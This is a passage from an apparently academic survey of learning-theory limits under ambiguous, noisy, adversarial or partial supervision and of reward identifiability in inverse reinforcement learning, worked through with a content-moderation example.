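| w = +1 | A | 55% | 55% |
| w = −1 | B | 55% | 45% |

The third column follows the definition literally. In the second world, labels favour the better action, B, only 45% of the time, so they favour A 55% of the time, as in the first world. The channel is then target-blind. A learner loses at least γ/2 in one of the worlds however many queries it makes, so the true limit is higher than Gaikwad's bound and does not decay. The decaying bound requires the fourth column, where the probability refers to a fixed action. The function κ(ε) compares ½ + ε with ½ − ε, as that column does.

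The two versions describe different problems. Gaikwad compares biased feedback to a broken compass that points the wrong way in certain regions. The literal definition matches this comparison, because the labels are misleading in one world and correct in the other, and the learner cannot tell which world it is in. In the fourth column, labels favour the better action in both worlds, so the feedback is weak but never misleading. Labels that were always wrong would not create a permanent floor either if the learner knew about the fault, because it could reverse them.

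An earlier version of the paper used such a reversed channel and claimed a different limit, a loss of at least γ/5 when the number of queries is below a threshold. That limit cannot hold for small α. Rewards in that version are γ above or below one half, so a learner that picks the worse action in every hard context loses 2αγ. With α = 0.05, that loss is γ/10, half the claimed minimum. The proof works only if hard contexts make up more than a fifth of the total.

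Gaikwad also proves a positive result about *query routing*, which means using the available queries on the contexts where they matter. If a "calibration oracle" marks the hard contexts, the learner can identify the world with on the order of 1/(αε²) queries. For example, take the fourth-column channel with α = ε = 0.05, and assume that labels in the remaining contexts are fair coin flips. A majority vote over about 400 labels from hard contexts is then right roughly 98% of the time. Hard contexts come up once in 20, so the learner has to look through about 8,000 contexts to find 400 hard ones, but it needs labels only for those 400. Without the oracle, a learner that counts the votes from all contexts together would need about 160,000 labels for the same reliability, because coin flips make up 95% of its data.

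An imperfect detector helps less. If it catches only half of the hard contexts, the learner must look through 16,000 contexts to collect its 400 labels.

With the literal channel, routing does not help. The learner would know exactly where the labels are unreliable, but in those contexts 55% of the labels would favour A in both worlds. To benefit from the oracle, the learner would have to send its questions about the marked contexts to someone whose answers depend on the target.

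### Limited capacity and Fano's inequality

Another way to bound the error is to count how much information the feedback carries. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models a person who gives feedback as a two-stage channel. What the person wants shapes a judgement, which then shapes the feedback that the learner sees. Each stage can pass on only a limited amount of information, so the feedback can carry no more than the lower of the two limits, C, measured in bits per piece of feedback.

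Cao combines the limit with Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. Suppose that someone has to identify one of M equally likely possibilities after receiving C bits of information about it. The inequality states that their probability of error is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂M. If every wrong identification costs at least L, the expected loss is at least

L × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂M),

or zero if this is negative. With 1,024 possible targets, log₂M is 10. If the feedback carries 4 bits, the learner picks the wrong target at least half the time. Reducing the error to 10% would take at least 8 bits.

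The result depends on several assumptions. Every action must incur a loss of at least L under all but at most one of the M targets, which rules out compromises that would do tolerably under many of them. The target must also be drawn uniformly at random, so the bound applies to the average over targets. The worst case is at least as bad as that average. Finally, the result requires a value for C, and Cao lists measuring it as a task for future research.

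Fano's inequality is most useful when there are many targets and some information gets through. With only two targets, log₂M is 1 and the bound is zero even if the feedback carries no information, whereas Le Cam's argument gives an error of one half for the same guess. The Fano bound also depends on which targets are chosen. Cao's examples include learning how a person would rank several items, with the share of wrongly ordered pairs as the loss. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, but two of these can differ on just one of the 45 pairs, so L is 1/45. If every order is included as a target and the feedback carries no information, the bound is about 2%. Le Cam's argument needs only one order and its exact reverse. These disagree on every pair, so a learner without information cannot guarantee an error below 50%. A Fano bound based on fewer orders that differ more from each other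 would also be higher than 2%.

Cao stresses that the bound does not depend on the number of labels and concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome it. This follows from his set-up, in which the learner makes each decision from one piece of feedback and every new sample comes with a newly drawn target. Earlier feedback is about other targets, so it does not help with the current one. The set-up might suit an assistant that receives one vague request from each of many strangers.

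A designer who trains a moderator has a single target, and all the labels concern it. If the labels are independent given the target and the comments, m of them can carry up to mC bits, and the bound becomes

L × (1 − (mC + 1)/log₂M).

With 1,024 targets and 4 bits per label, this bound reaches zero at the third label. At 0.01 bits per label, it reaches zero at the 900th label. For a fixed target, a narrow channel therefore makes learning slow, but Fano's inequality gives a limit that persists however much data there is only when C is exactly zero, as it is for a target-blind channel.

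## Noise, partial labels and missing feedback

Wrong labels, incomplete labels and missing feedback can all resemble ambiguity, because each leaves a learner unsure of the right answer. More data often removes that uncertainty, and the conditions under which it does are well understood.

### Random mistakes

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, study a labeller who knows the right answer but reports the opposite one with probability η, independently each time. Consider a rule that is wrong on a share d of cases. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its disagreement rate is

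d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

If the noise rate η is below one half, the right rule has the lowest rate of disagreement with the labels, so the learner can find it by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose the moderation labellers know the designer meant the literal reading but give the wrong label 10% of the time. The literal reading then disagrees with 10% of the labels and the broad reading with 26%. If the labellers are wrong 40% of the time, the rates are 40% and 44%.

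A smaller gap takes more labels to detect. With N candidate rules, the method finds one with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labels is at least

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

Raising η from 10% to 40% multiplies this number by 16, and raising it from 10% to 49% multiplies it by 1,600. But there is no error floor, because the designer can still choose ε as small as they like.

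The learner does not need to know η in advance. The right rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is an estimate of η. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, explains how to correct other statistics once η is known. If 34% of a group of comments are labeled "toxic" and η is 10%, the true share of toxic comments is (0.34 − 0.10)/0.8, or 30%.

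The learner must assume that the noise rate η is below one half. Labels that are wrong 90% of the time look exactly like labels for the opposite target that are wrong 10% of the time. If η is exactly one half, the labels contain no information about the target.

Kearns and Li prove in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that random mistakes can also set a minimum error that more data cannot remove if the learner sees only one kind of example. Imagine an archive that contains only comments that moderators removed as toxic, 10% of them by mistake. Insults make up 80% of the archive, sarcastic attacks 10%, and swearing at nobody in particular 10%. The sarcastic attacks may be toxic and the swearing removed by mistake, or the other way round. A larger archive would have the same proportions, so it would not show which is true. If the learner also saw the comments that the moderators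 kept, it could check whether they removed most sarcastic attacks or only a few.

### Deliberate corruption

Noise chosen by an adversary can do more damage than random noise. In a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example has a probability η of being controlled by an adversary, who knows the target and can replace the example with anything. Kearns and Li prove that no learner in this model can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), however many examples it has. For η = 10%, this bound is about 11%.

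Their proof also makes two targets indistinguishable. Suppose that the literal and broad readings differ on one ninth of genuine comments, and that the adversary controls 10% of the examples. Of every 100 examples, 90 are genuine, and ten of those are disputed comments with the right label. The adversary adds ten disputed comments with the wrong label. The learner therefore sees ten disputed comments labelled "safe" and ten labelled "toxic", whichever reading the designer meant. In general, the adversary can hide a disagreement mass D if

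η ≥ (1 − η)D, or equivalently D ≤ η/(1 − η).

Kearns and Li require the error to be low with high probability, so their lower bound on the error is D. Choosing between the readings by coin toss gives an expected error of D/2, about 5.6%, which matches the bound for a blind channel.

With the original figure of D = 20%, the same adversary fails. Every 100 examples include 18 disputed comments with the right label and ten with the wrong one, so a learner that knows the maximum corruption rate can identify the reading. To hide a 20% disagreement, the adversary would need to control a sixth of the examples. Learning is slow when the corruption rate is close to this threshold. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, reaching an error of ε when the corruption rate is Δ below the threshold takes at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples, apart from logarithmic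 factors, so halving Δ quadruples this minimum.

The floor shrinks as the adversary controls less of the data, from about 1% when η is 1% to zero when η is zero. Anahtarci contrasts this with ambiguity, where the floor depends on how much the readings differ, not on how much of the data is corrupted. A target-blind labeller hides the full 20% disagreement even when no examples are corrupted.

Under nasty noise, a stronger adversary can look at the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, explain that the best achievable error is still proportional to η if computing time is unlimited. For algorithms that must run in a reasonable time, they find that nasty noise can be much harder to handle than Valiant's version when the learner only has to succeed on one known distribution of cases.

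### Mistakes that depend on the case

Labellers usually make more mistakes on some cases than on others. Suppose that the designer meant the broad reading, and that the labellers get 60% of sarcastic attacks wrong but only 5% of other comments. If 16% of all their labels are wrong, the error rate is far below one half, but the broad reading still disagrees with more labels than the literal reading, which disagrees with only 12%. A learner that minimises disagreements will settle on the wrong reading, and more labels will make this outcome more certain.

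Angluin and Laird describe a similar case with two inputs, where the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels and a wrong rule disagrees with 47.2%.

The labels in the moderation example could also be explained by noise. The labellers call 40% of sarcastic attacks toxic, which would also happen if the designer meant the literal reading and the labellers got 40% of these comments wrong. The two explanations are observationally equivalent. Anahtarci notes that the target and the noise cannot be separated if the noise may depend on the input without restriction, but cites a 2020 result by Cheng and colleagues that learning is possible when this noise is bounded and some further conditions hold.

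One simple restriction is that the error rate is below one half for every comment. Each comment's more common label is then the right one, and enough data will reveal it. In the example, a learner that makes this assumption will choose the literal reading, which is wrong if the designer meant the broad one.

Labels from a target-blind model can also be described as input-dependent noise. If the model labels a sarcastic comment toxic with probability q, its error rate on that comment is q under the literal reading and 1 − q under the broad one. Unless q is exactly one half, one of these rates is below one half, so a learner that assumes error rates below one half everywhere will find a reading that fits. That reading will be the one that matches the model's more likely label, whatever the designer meant.

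### Partial labels

Some labels are incomplete rather than wrong. A newspaper caption may name the three people in a photograph without specifying which face belongs to whom, so each face comes with a set of three possible names. In *Learning from Partial Labels*, Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011) trained a system on such sets, using screenplays that listed the characters in each scene of the TV series *Lost*. The system misnamed 6% of faces when there were eight characters to choose from and 13% when there were 32.

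Cour and colleagues measure the difficulty of such a problem by its *ambiguity degree*, written γ here. Every set is assumed to contain the right label, and each wrong label has some probability of appearing with it, which can vary from case to case. The ambiguity degree is the highest of these probabilities. It is 0 for ordinary labels and 1 if some wrong label always accompanies the right one.

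Suppose the moderator has three labels, "safe", "borderline" and "toxic", and the correct label for insults is "toxic". For each insult, the labeller gives either the set {toxic, borderline} or the set {toxic, safe}, with equal probability. Then γ is 0.5, and only "toxic" appears in every set. The probability that a wrong label appears in all of the first ten sets is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. If the labeller always gives {toxic, borderline}, γ is 1, and no number of sets will rule out "borderline".

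Cour and colleagues give an example in which every comment's label is uncertain. Suppose that some comments always come with the candidate labels {borderline, toxic} and the rest always with {borderline, safe}. "Borderline" may be the right label for every comment or for none of them. These two targets disagree on every comment, so D is 1 and no learner can guarantee an expected error below 50%.

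When γ is below 1, a learner can estimate its true error without ever seeing a complete label. It counts how often its answer lies outside the given set. Each wrong answer has a chance of at least 1 − γ of being outside, so

true error ≤ (share of answers outside the set) / (1 − γ).

If 3% of answers fall outside their candidate sets and the ambiguity degree γ is 0.5, the true error is at most 6%. If γ is 0.9, the bound rises to 30%. Cour and colleagues show that if a share δ of cases has a higher ambiguity degree, one can ignore those cases when calculating γ and add δ to the bound, so a few very ambiguous cases weaken it only slightly.

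Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, prove that γ < 1 is enough for learning, provided that the learner's set of rules contains the right one and is not too complex. The sample size they give grows roughly in proportion to 1/ln(2/(1 + γ)), so it is about 57 times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.5, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even if "borderline" always accompanies "toxic", the learner can still succeed as long as none of its rules would ever call a toxic comment borderline. Learning by this method is impossible only if some wrong rule always gives an answer inside the set.

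For group photographs with captions, Liu and Dietterich give the condition that no two names always appear together. A learner can check this with enough captions.

Cabannes, Bach and Rudi (2021), in *Disambiguation of Weak Supervision leading to Exponential Convergence rates*, resolve partial labels, which are sets of possible labels, by preferring explanations in which each input has one definite label. If half of the labellers describe a picture as "feline" and half as "orange with black stripes", the method concludes that it always shows a tiger. The descriptions would be explained equally well if such pictures showed a cat 20% of the time, a lion 30%, and an orange car with black stripes 50%, and only the preference for definite labels rules this out. When each input has exactly one label that appears in all of its sets, and some regularity conditions hold, the method's error falls exponentially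 with the number of examples.

### Signals in place of losses

A moderator that learns on live traffic may never find out whether its decisions were right. Researchers study this problem as *partial monitoring*. *Minimax Regret of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games in Stochastic Environments* (Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) analyses a version in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action and the environment produces an outcome. The action and outcome determine a loss and a signal, but the learner sees only the signal. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

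The smallest worst-case regret over T rounds grows at one of four rates, apart from logarithmic factors. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proved this for almost all games with two outcomes and named the four classes of games. Bartók and colleagues extended the result to games with any finite number of outcomes, assuming that each round's outcome is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The table illustrates the classes with a moderator that publishes or removes comments and loses 1 for each wrong decision.

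| Class | Growth of regret | Regret after a million rounds, ignoring constants | Version of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | No comment is harmful, so publishing is always right |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 | Publishing a comment reveals whether it was harmful |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Only asking a reviewer, at a cost of 1, reveals this |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | Nothing reveals this |

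*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains that the easy and hard games differ in how much regret the learner incurs to get information. Suppose one of the two decisions is better by Δ per round on average. Finding out which takes about 1/Δ² informative rounds. In the easy game, each of these rounds adds at most Δ to the regret, because the learner only has to publish a comment when removing it would have been slightly better. The total is about 1/Δ. In the hard game, each informative round adds about 1, so the total is about 1/Δ². The learner can also guess without investigating and lose at most TΔ over T rounds. The worst case is the Δ at which investigating and guessing lead to the same regret. This Δ is 1/√T in the easy game, which gives a regret of √T, and T^(−1/3) in the hard game, which gives T^(2/3).

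In the hopeless game, the moderator gets the same acknowledgement after every decision. Consider two worlds, one where all comments are harmful and one where all are harmless. Removing everything incurs no loss in the first, and publishing everything incurs none in the second. Each decision is wrong in exactly one of these worlds, so by the two-target argument with D = 1, the moderator's expected regret is at least T/2 in one of them.

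More generally, *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) defines hopeless games as those that are not globally observable. Roughly, even the signals from all actions together do not determine which action is best in these games. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved in 2001 that regret either grows linearly, as it does in hopeless games, or can be kept to the order of T^(3/4), and later work lowered the T^(3/4) bound to T^(2/3).

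A game can be hopeless even when signals are frequent. If the target-blind labelling model gave feedback on every decision the moderator made, the 10% floor would still apply, so regret would grow by at least 100 per thousand comments under one of the readings.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that the classification describes only how regret grows with T, and that existing bounds for easy games contain constants that can be arbitrarily large. It also mentions a different definition of regret that compares the learner with an achievable objective. Under that definition, a learner that tosses a coin in the hopeless game has no regret, although half of its decisions are still wrong.

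### What unlimited data can remove

The table compares these channels with target-blind supervision when the learner has unlimited data and computing power, and can express the right rule.

| Channel | Condition for removing the error | Error that remains otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | A rate below one half, and examples of both kinds | At a rate of exactly one half, the same as without labels |
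| An adversary who controls a share η of examples | η = 0 | At least η/(1 − η) with high-probability guarantees, or half of that in expectation |
| Flips that depend on the input | A restriction that separates target from noise, such as a rate below one half on every case | At least D/2 for two targets that the noise makes equivalent |
| Partial labels | No wrong label always accompanies the right one, or the learner can exclude those that do | At least half of the cases on which two equivalent labellings differ |
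| Signals in place of losses | The signals from all actions together reveal which action is best | A constant average loss per round, so regret grows in proportion to T |
| Target-blind labels | None, if the candidate targets differ | At least D/2 |

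## Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

When a system has to take a series of actions, the target is a reward function, which scores each step. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner tries to infer this function from someone's actions. Other methods use people's comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. Different reward functions often fit such data equally well, however much of it there is.

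Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this problem degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is the same at every step, so all behaviour earns the same total and anything an expert does is optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing, among the rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal, one that separates it as sharply as possible from other behaviour. This rules out the constant reward, but the data do not show that the chosen reward is the one the expert had in mind.

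### Four rewards for one moderator

Suppose the moderator now looks after whole discussions. At each step a discussion is either calm or heated, and the moderator either posts a reminder of the rules or ignores the discussion. A reminder makes the discussion calm at the next step, and ignoring the discussion makes it heated. The designer values a calm step at 3 and a heated step at −1, and subtracts 1 for each reminder.

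The moderator maximises the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, where a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ. With γ = 0.5, always posting reminders in a calm discussion has a return of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. Ignoring the discussion once and then always posting reminders has a return of 3. In a heated discussion, the same two plans have returns of 0 and −1. Posting a reminder is therefore better than ignoring the discussion by 1 in both states, so the optimal *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, is to post one every time.

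A transformation called *potential shaping* changes the rewards without changing this policy. If an action a leads from state s to state s′, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, assigns any number to each state. Let Φ be 0 for calm and 4 for heated. The reward for letting a calm discussion become heated rises from 3 to 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, which looks like an incentive to start arguments. But the next step begins in a heated discussion and loses 4, which is worth 2 after discounting, so the bonus disappears.

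The same cancellation happens along any sequence of steps. Each potential on the way is added once and subtracted once, so over an unlimited number of steps the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The return of every plan that starts there shifts by the same amount, so the plans keep their ranking.

The table gives four rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

| Reward | Calm, remind | Calm, ignore | Heated, remind | Heated, ignore |
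|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Shaped, with Φ(heated) = 4 | 2 | 5 | −6 | −3 |
| Reminder reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State-only reward | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The reminder reward gives the moderator 1 for every reminder, whatever the mood of the discussion, while the state-only reward depends only on the mood. In all four rows, sending a reminder is better than ignoring the discussion by exactly 1 in both states, once future rewards are included.

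### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to use the reward for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They describe a data source as a function f that maps a reward to the unlimited data it would produce. Two rewards belong to the same class if f gives the same data for both, and the class containing the true reward is the identified set.

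A use of the reward is also a function, g, for example one that turns a reward into its optimal policies. It sorts rewards into classes that the designer has no need to separate. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when every class of the data source lies inside a class of the use:

if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The four rewards all lead to the same policy, so the ambiguity is harmless for automating moderation of these discussions. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how much the designer dislikes arguments, because a calm step is worth 4 more than a heated one under the original reward, 2 more under the state-only reward, and no more under the reminder reward. The target-blind labels in the earlier moderation example also fail the test, because they put the literal and broad readings in one class, while the moderator has to label sarcastic comments one way or the other.

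### What demonstrations and comparisons determine

An optimal demonstrator shows which actions are best but not how much better they are than the alternatives. In the discussion example, a learner could choose any value for each of the two states and any positive penalty for ignoring a discussion in each state. Whatever it chose, some reward function would match those values and penalties and make constant reminders optimal.

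This result from Skalse and colleagues assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least occasionally, so an action that never occurs must be worse. The assumption rules out a constant reward, under which every action is optimal and the demonstrator would sometimes ignore discussions. Without the assumption, a constant reward also fits the behaviour, and the ambiguity is no longer harmless, because a system that maximises a constant reward has no reason to post reminders.

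A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus that of the best action, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. With β = 1, the demonstrator chooses the better of two actions 73% of the time if the gap between them is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2. The frequencies therefore determine the size of each gap. Under all four rewards in the table, the demonstrator would choose reminders 73% of the time, so even these frequencies cannot distinguish the rewards.

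The following table summarises the results for unlimited data from a single environment. A *fragment* is any finite piece of behaviour, including a single step or no steps.

| Data source | What remains open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes | Yes |
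| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of steps that no run can reach | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of the rewards | Not always |

Noisy comparisons of fragments separate all four rewards in the discussion example because fragments can start and stop anywhere. Comparisons of complete runs can't separate the original and shaped rewards if every discussion starts calm, because each run then has the same return under both. Language model developers usually ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. The learner can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt and still fit these comparisons, but the constants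 don't change which answer to a prompt is best.

### Strength of preference in error rates

Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones, which give only the order of the outcomes and can leave the optimal policy undetermined. Suppose an assistant can give a safe answer, which is always acceptable, or an ambitious one, which is excellent half the time and useless the other half. Raters who never err will rank excellent above acceptable and acceptable above useless. This ranking fits values of 4, 1 and 0, but it also fits 4, 3 and 0. The ambitious answer is worth 2 on average in both cases, so it is better than the safe answer in the first and worse in the second.

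Errors can settle it if raters make more of them when two outcomes are close in value. In the Boltzmann model of comparisons, a rater prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two outcomes. The table uses β = 1.

| Comparison | Values 4, 1, 0 | Values 4, 3, 0 | Raters who never err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent preferred to acceptable | 95% | 73% | 100% |
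| Acceptable preferred to useless | 73% | 95% | 100% |

If β is known, comparing a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, reveals the step's exact reward. If raters prefer the step with probability p, its reward is (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, when β = 1 and raters prefer the step 88% of the time, its reward is about 2. If β is unknown, the comparisons determine the reward only up to its scale, which doesn't affect the optimal policy.

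Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the form of the noise. Suppose raters pick the wrong outcome 10% of the time in every comparison, perhaps because they press the wrong button. The percentages are then all 90% and show only how the raters rank the outcomes. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise would still infer strengths of preference from them. Because the two gaps look equally large, it would place the acceptable answer halfway between the other two, however close the raters thought it was to either one.

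In this case the data could expose the false assumption. If each gap alone produces a 90% preference, the Boltzmann model predicts that raters will prefer excellent to useless 99% of the time, but they would do so only 90% of the time. Other false assumptions may not be detectable from the data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect every practical model of human choice to be wrong to some degree.

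Large differences in value are also hard to measure, which is a case of weak identification. With β = 1, a gap of 8 produces about 3 errors in 10,000 comparisons and a gap of 10 produces about 0.5, so telling them apart takes a great many comparisons.

Noiseless comparisons can sometimes also reveal strength of preference. If one step of action A is exactly as good as two steps of action B, then A's reward must be (1 + γ) times B's. Whether such ties exist depends on the environment.

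### Combining data sources

Two data sources can each distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues call such sources incomparable and prove that combining them leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either source alone.

In the discussion example, the demonstrations fix the two gaps but cannot separate the four rewards. Noiseless comparisons can rule out some of them. If a reliable rater judges a reminder in a heated discussion to be worse than no step at all, that excludes the reminder reward. If the rater also strictly prefers a calm step without a reminder to one with a reminder, that excludes the state-only reward.

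The original and shaped rewards rank all the single steps in the same order, but they can rank longer fragments differently. Under the original reward, three reminders in a row in a discussion that starts heated have a return of −0.5, and ignoring a heated discussion once has a reward of −1, so a rater with this reward would prefer the three reminders. Under the shaped reward, the values are −4.5 and −3, so a rater would prefer to ignore the discussion once.

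Skalse and colleagues find that most common data sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so adding another source may do little to resolve them. Data from several environments is more promising.

### Rewards in a changed environment

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can cause harm in another. Suppose that on a new platform, reminders provoke users and make discussions heated, while discussions calm down if the moderator ignores them. Under the original reward, the moderator should now ignore every discussion, which earns a return of 6 from a calm start. A moderator that learned the reminder reward will keep posting reminders and earn a return of 0 under the original reward.

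No policy does well under both rewards. Let x be the number of reminders the moderator posts, with later ones discounted as rewards are, so that x lies between 0 and 2. The *regret*, or shortfall from the best possible return, is 3x if the original reward is correct and 2 − x if the reminder reward is. The larger of the two is always at least 1.5, so even unlimited demonstrations from the old platform cannot guarantee a regret below 1.5 on the new one.

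Potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment, provided that Φ(s′) refers to the state that actually comes next, so shaping alone would not cause this failure. The rewards in the table were calculated from the old platform's next states, and a learner that stores them by state and action reuses them on a platform where they are wrong.

The ambiguity can be much larger when the reward depends on the next state. A demonstrator has to choose an action before finding out what it leads to, so the choice depends only on the action's average reward over the possible outcomes. Suppose that a different kind of reminder calms a heated discussion half the time, and that the true reward is 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The average is 0.5. A reward of −52 for success and 53 for failure has the same average, so it predicts the same behaviour. If the reminder starts to work 60% of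 the time, the true average rises to 0.6, while the false reward's average falls to

0.6 × (−52) + 0.4 × 53 = −10.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose outcome probabilities change between two environments, and for any number, some reward has the right average in the old environment and that number as its average in the new one. The proof uses two linear equations, one for each environment, which have a joint solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. A reward learned from demonstrations can therefore be unconstrained wherever the dynamics have changed, even if the change is small.

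Knowing bounds on the rewards would weaken this conclusion. The change in dynamics was small, so the false reward had to be extreme. If the designer knew that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every reward averaging 0.5 in the old environment would average between 0.4 and 0.6 in the new one.

The theorem also does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and action. Skalse and Abate point out that earlier analyses made this assumption or a stronger one. But the assumption does not guarantee safe transfer, since all the rewards in the discussion example satisfy it and the reminder reward still fails on the new platform.

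The theorem covers data that, like policies, depend only on the expected values of actions. Raters who compare fragments, however, can see whether a reminder worked, and would clearly prefer a reward of 53 to one of −52. With Boltzmann noise, their comparisons determine the reward of every step that was possible in the old environment, leaving only newly possible steps unconstrained.

### The same result in econometrics

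Economists studied this ambiguity before machine learning researchers. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, a person repeatedly chooses among a few options, such as replacing a bus engine or keeping it running. The person always picks the best option, but which one is best depends partly on random influences that the researcher cannot observe. A common model in inverse reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under standard assumptions about the random influences and the size of the bonus, the two models give every action the same probability, so observed choices cannot show which model is right.

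Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that the economists' model determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the corresponding result for the model with a bonus. For any observed policy and any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward produces both. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n remain open. In the discussion example, two of the four numbers are open. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general sets of states and actions, where the rewards of steps that the expert never takes also remain open.

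Economists usually make the reward unique by fixing the payoff of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In the bus example, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher takes as given. Kang describes this as a normalisation and not a restriction, because every class of equivalent rewards contains one that satisfies it. This holds while the environment stays the same. Giving the moderator a reward of 0 for ignoring a discussion produces the reminder reward, the one that fails on the new platform. For predictions about a changed environment, the anchor's payoff has to be correct.

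Comparing policies in the current environment does not require knowing the reward. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show that the logarithm of each action's observed probability can be used in its place. In the discussion example, these logarithms are −0.31 for a reminder and −1.31 for ignoring the discussion. From a calm start, the return of constant reminders is 2 higher than that of never posting any, whether it is calculated from the logarithms or the original reward. On the new platform, reminders still come out 2 higher using the logarithms, but ignoring discussions comes out 6 higher using the original reward. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that policy comparisons are generally not identified if the dynamics or the discount factor change.

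*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* uses a different restriction. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the classifier's structure is meant to separate the reward from the potential. Kang finds that this recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action's outcome is deterministic, the data cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and training reaches its exact optimum.

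In the discussion example, the first condition leads to the state-only reward, which gives the right policy on the platform where reminders provoke users. But if reminders had no effect, a moderator with this reward might go on posting them, while the original reward, which penalises posting, would lead it to stop.

### Feasible reward sets

Another approach keeps all the rewards that fit the data. This collection is called the *feasible reward set*, which is another name for the identified set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends it to demonstrators who all make mistakes. For each demonstrator, the learner receives a limit ε on how far that demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the optimum, and keeps the rewards under which this limit holds. It then takes the overlap of these sets, much as Manski combines the records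 of three clinicians.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink until every remaining reward makes the truly optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. The demonstrators must together cover enough situations for this to happen. The limits must also be nearly exact, because a limit that is too generous excludes few rewards and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

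Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that move an agent to another square. Each demonstrator could use only one portal. They measured how far the optimal policy fell short of the maximum under the learned reward. This shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. It fell only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a standard method that fits a single reward to all the data.

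A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it would score a perfect zero on this measure, and no limit on a demonstrator's shortfall can exclude it from the feasible set. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a policy assumed to be much worse. This rule resembles Ng and Russell's heuristic, and the low shortfall in the grid experiment is due to the rule as well as the data.

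In their experiment with a small language model, the task was to solve arithmetic problems with five tools, and each demonstrator could use only one of them correctly. The researchers measured how often the learned scores ranked a correct answer above one with at most one mistake. A constant reward does badly on this measure and would score 50%. The feasible-set method's score rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five, while the standard method averaged 32%.

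## Supervisors who err or see only part

Most of the results on reward functions assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator or rater chooses, and that this person sees everything relevant. If either assumption fails, a choice can reflect a mistake or a gap in the person's knowledge as well as their values.

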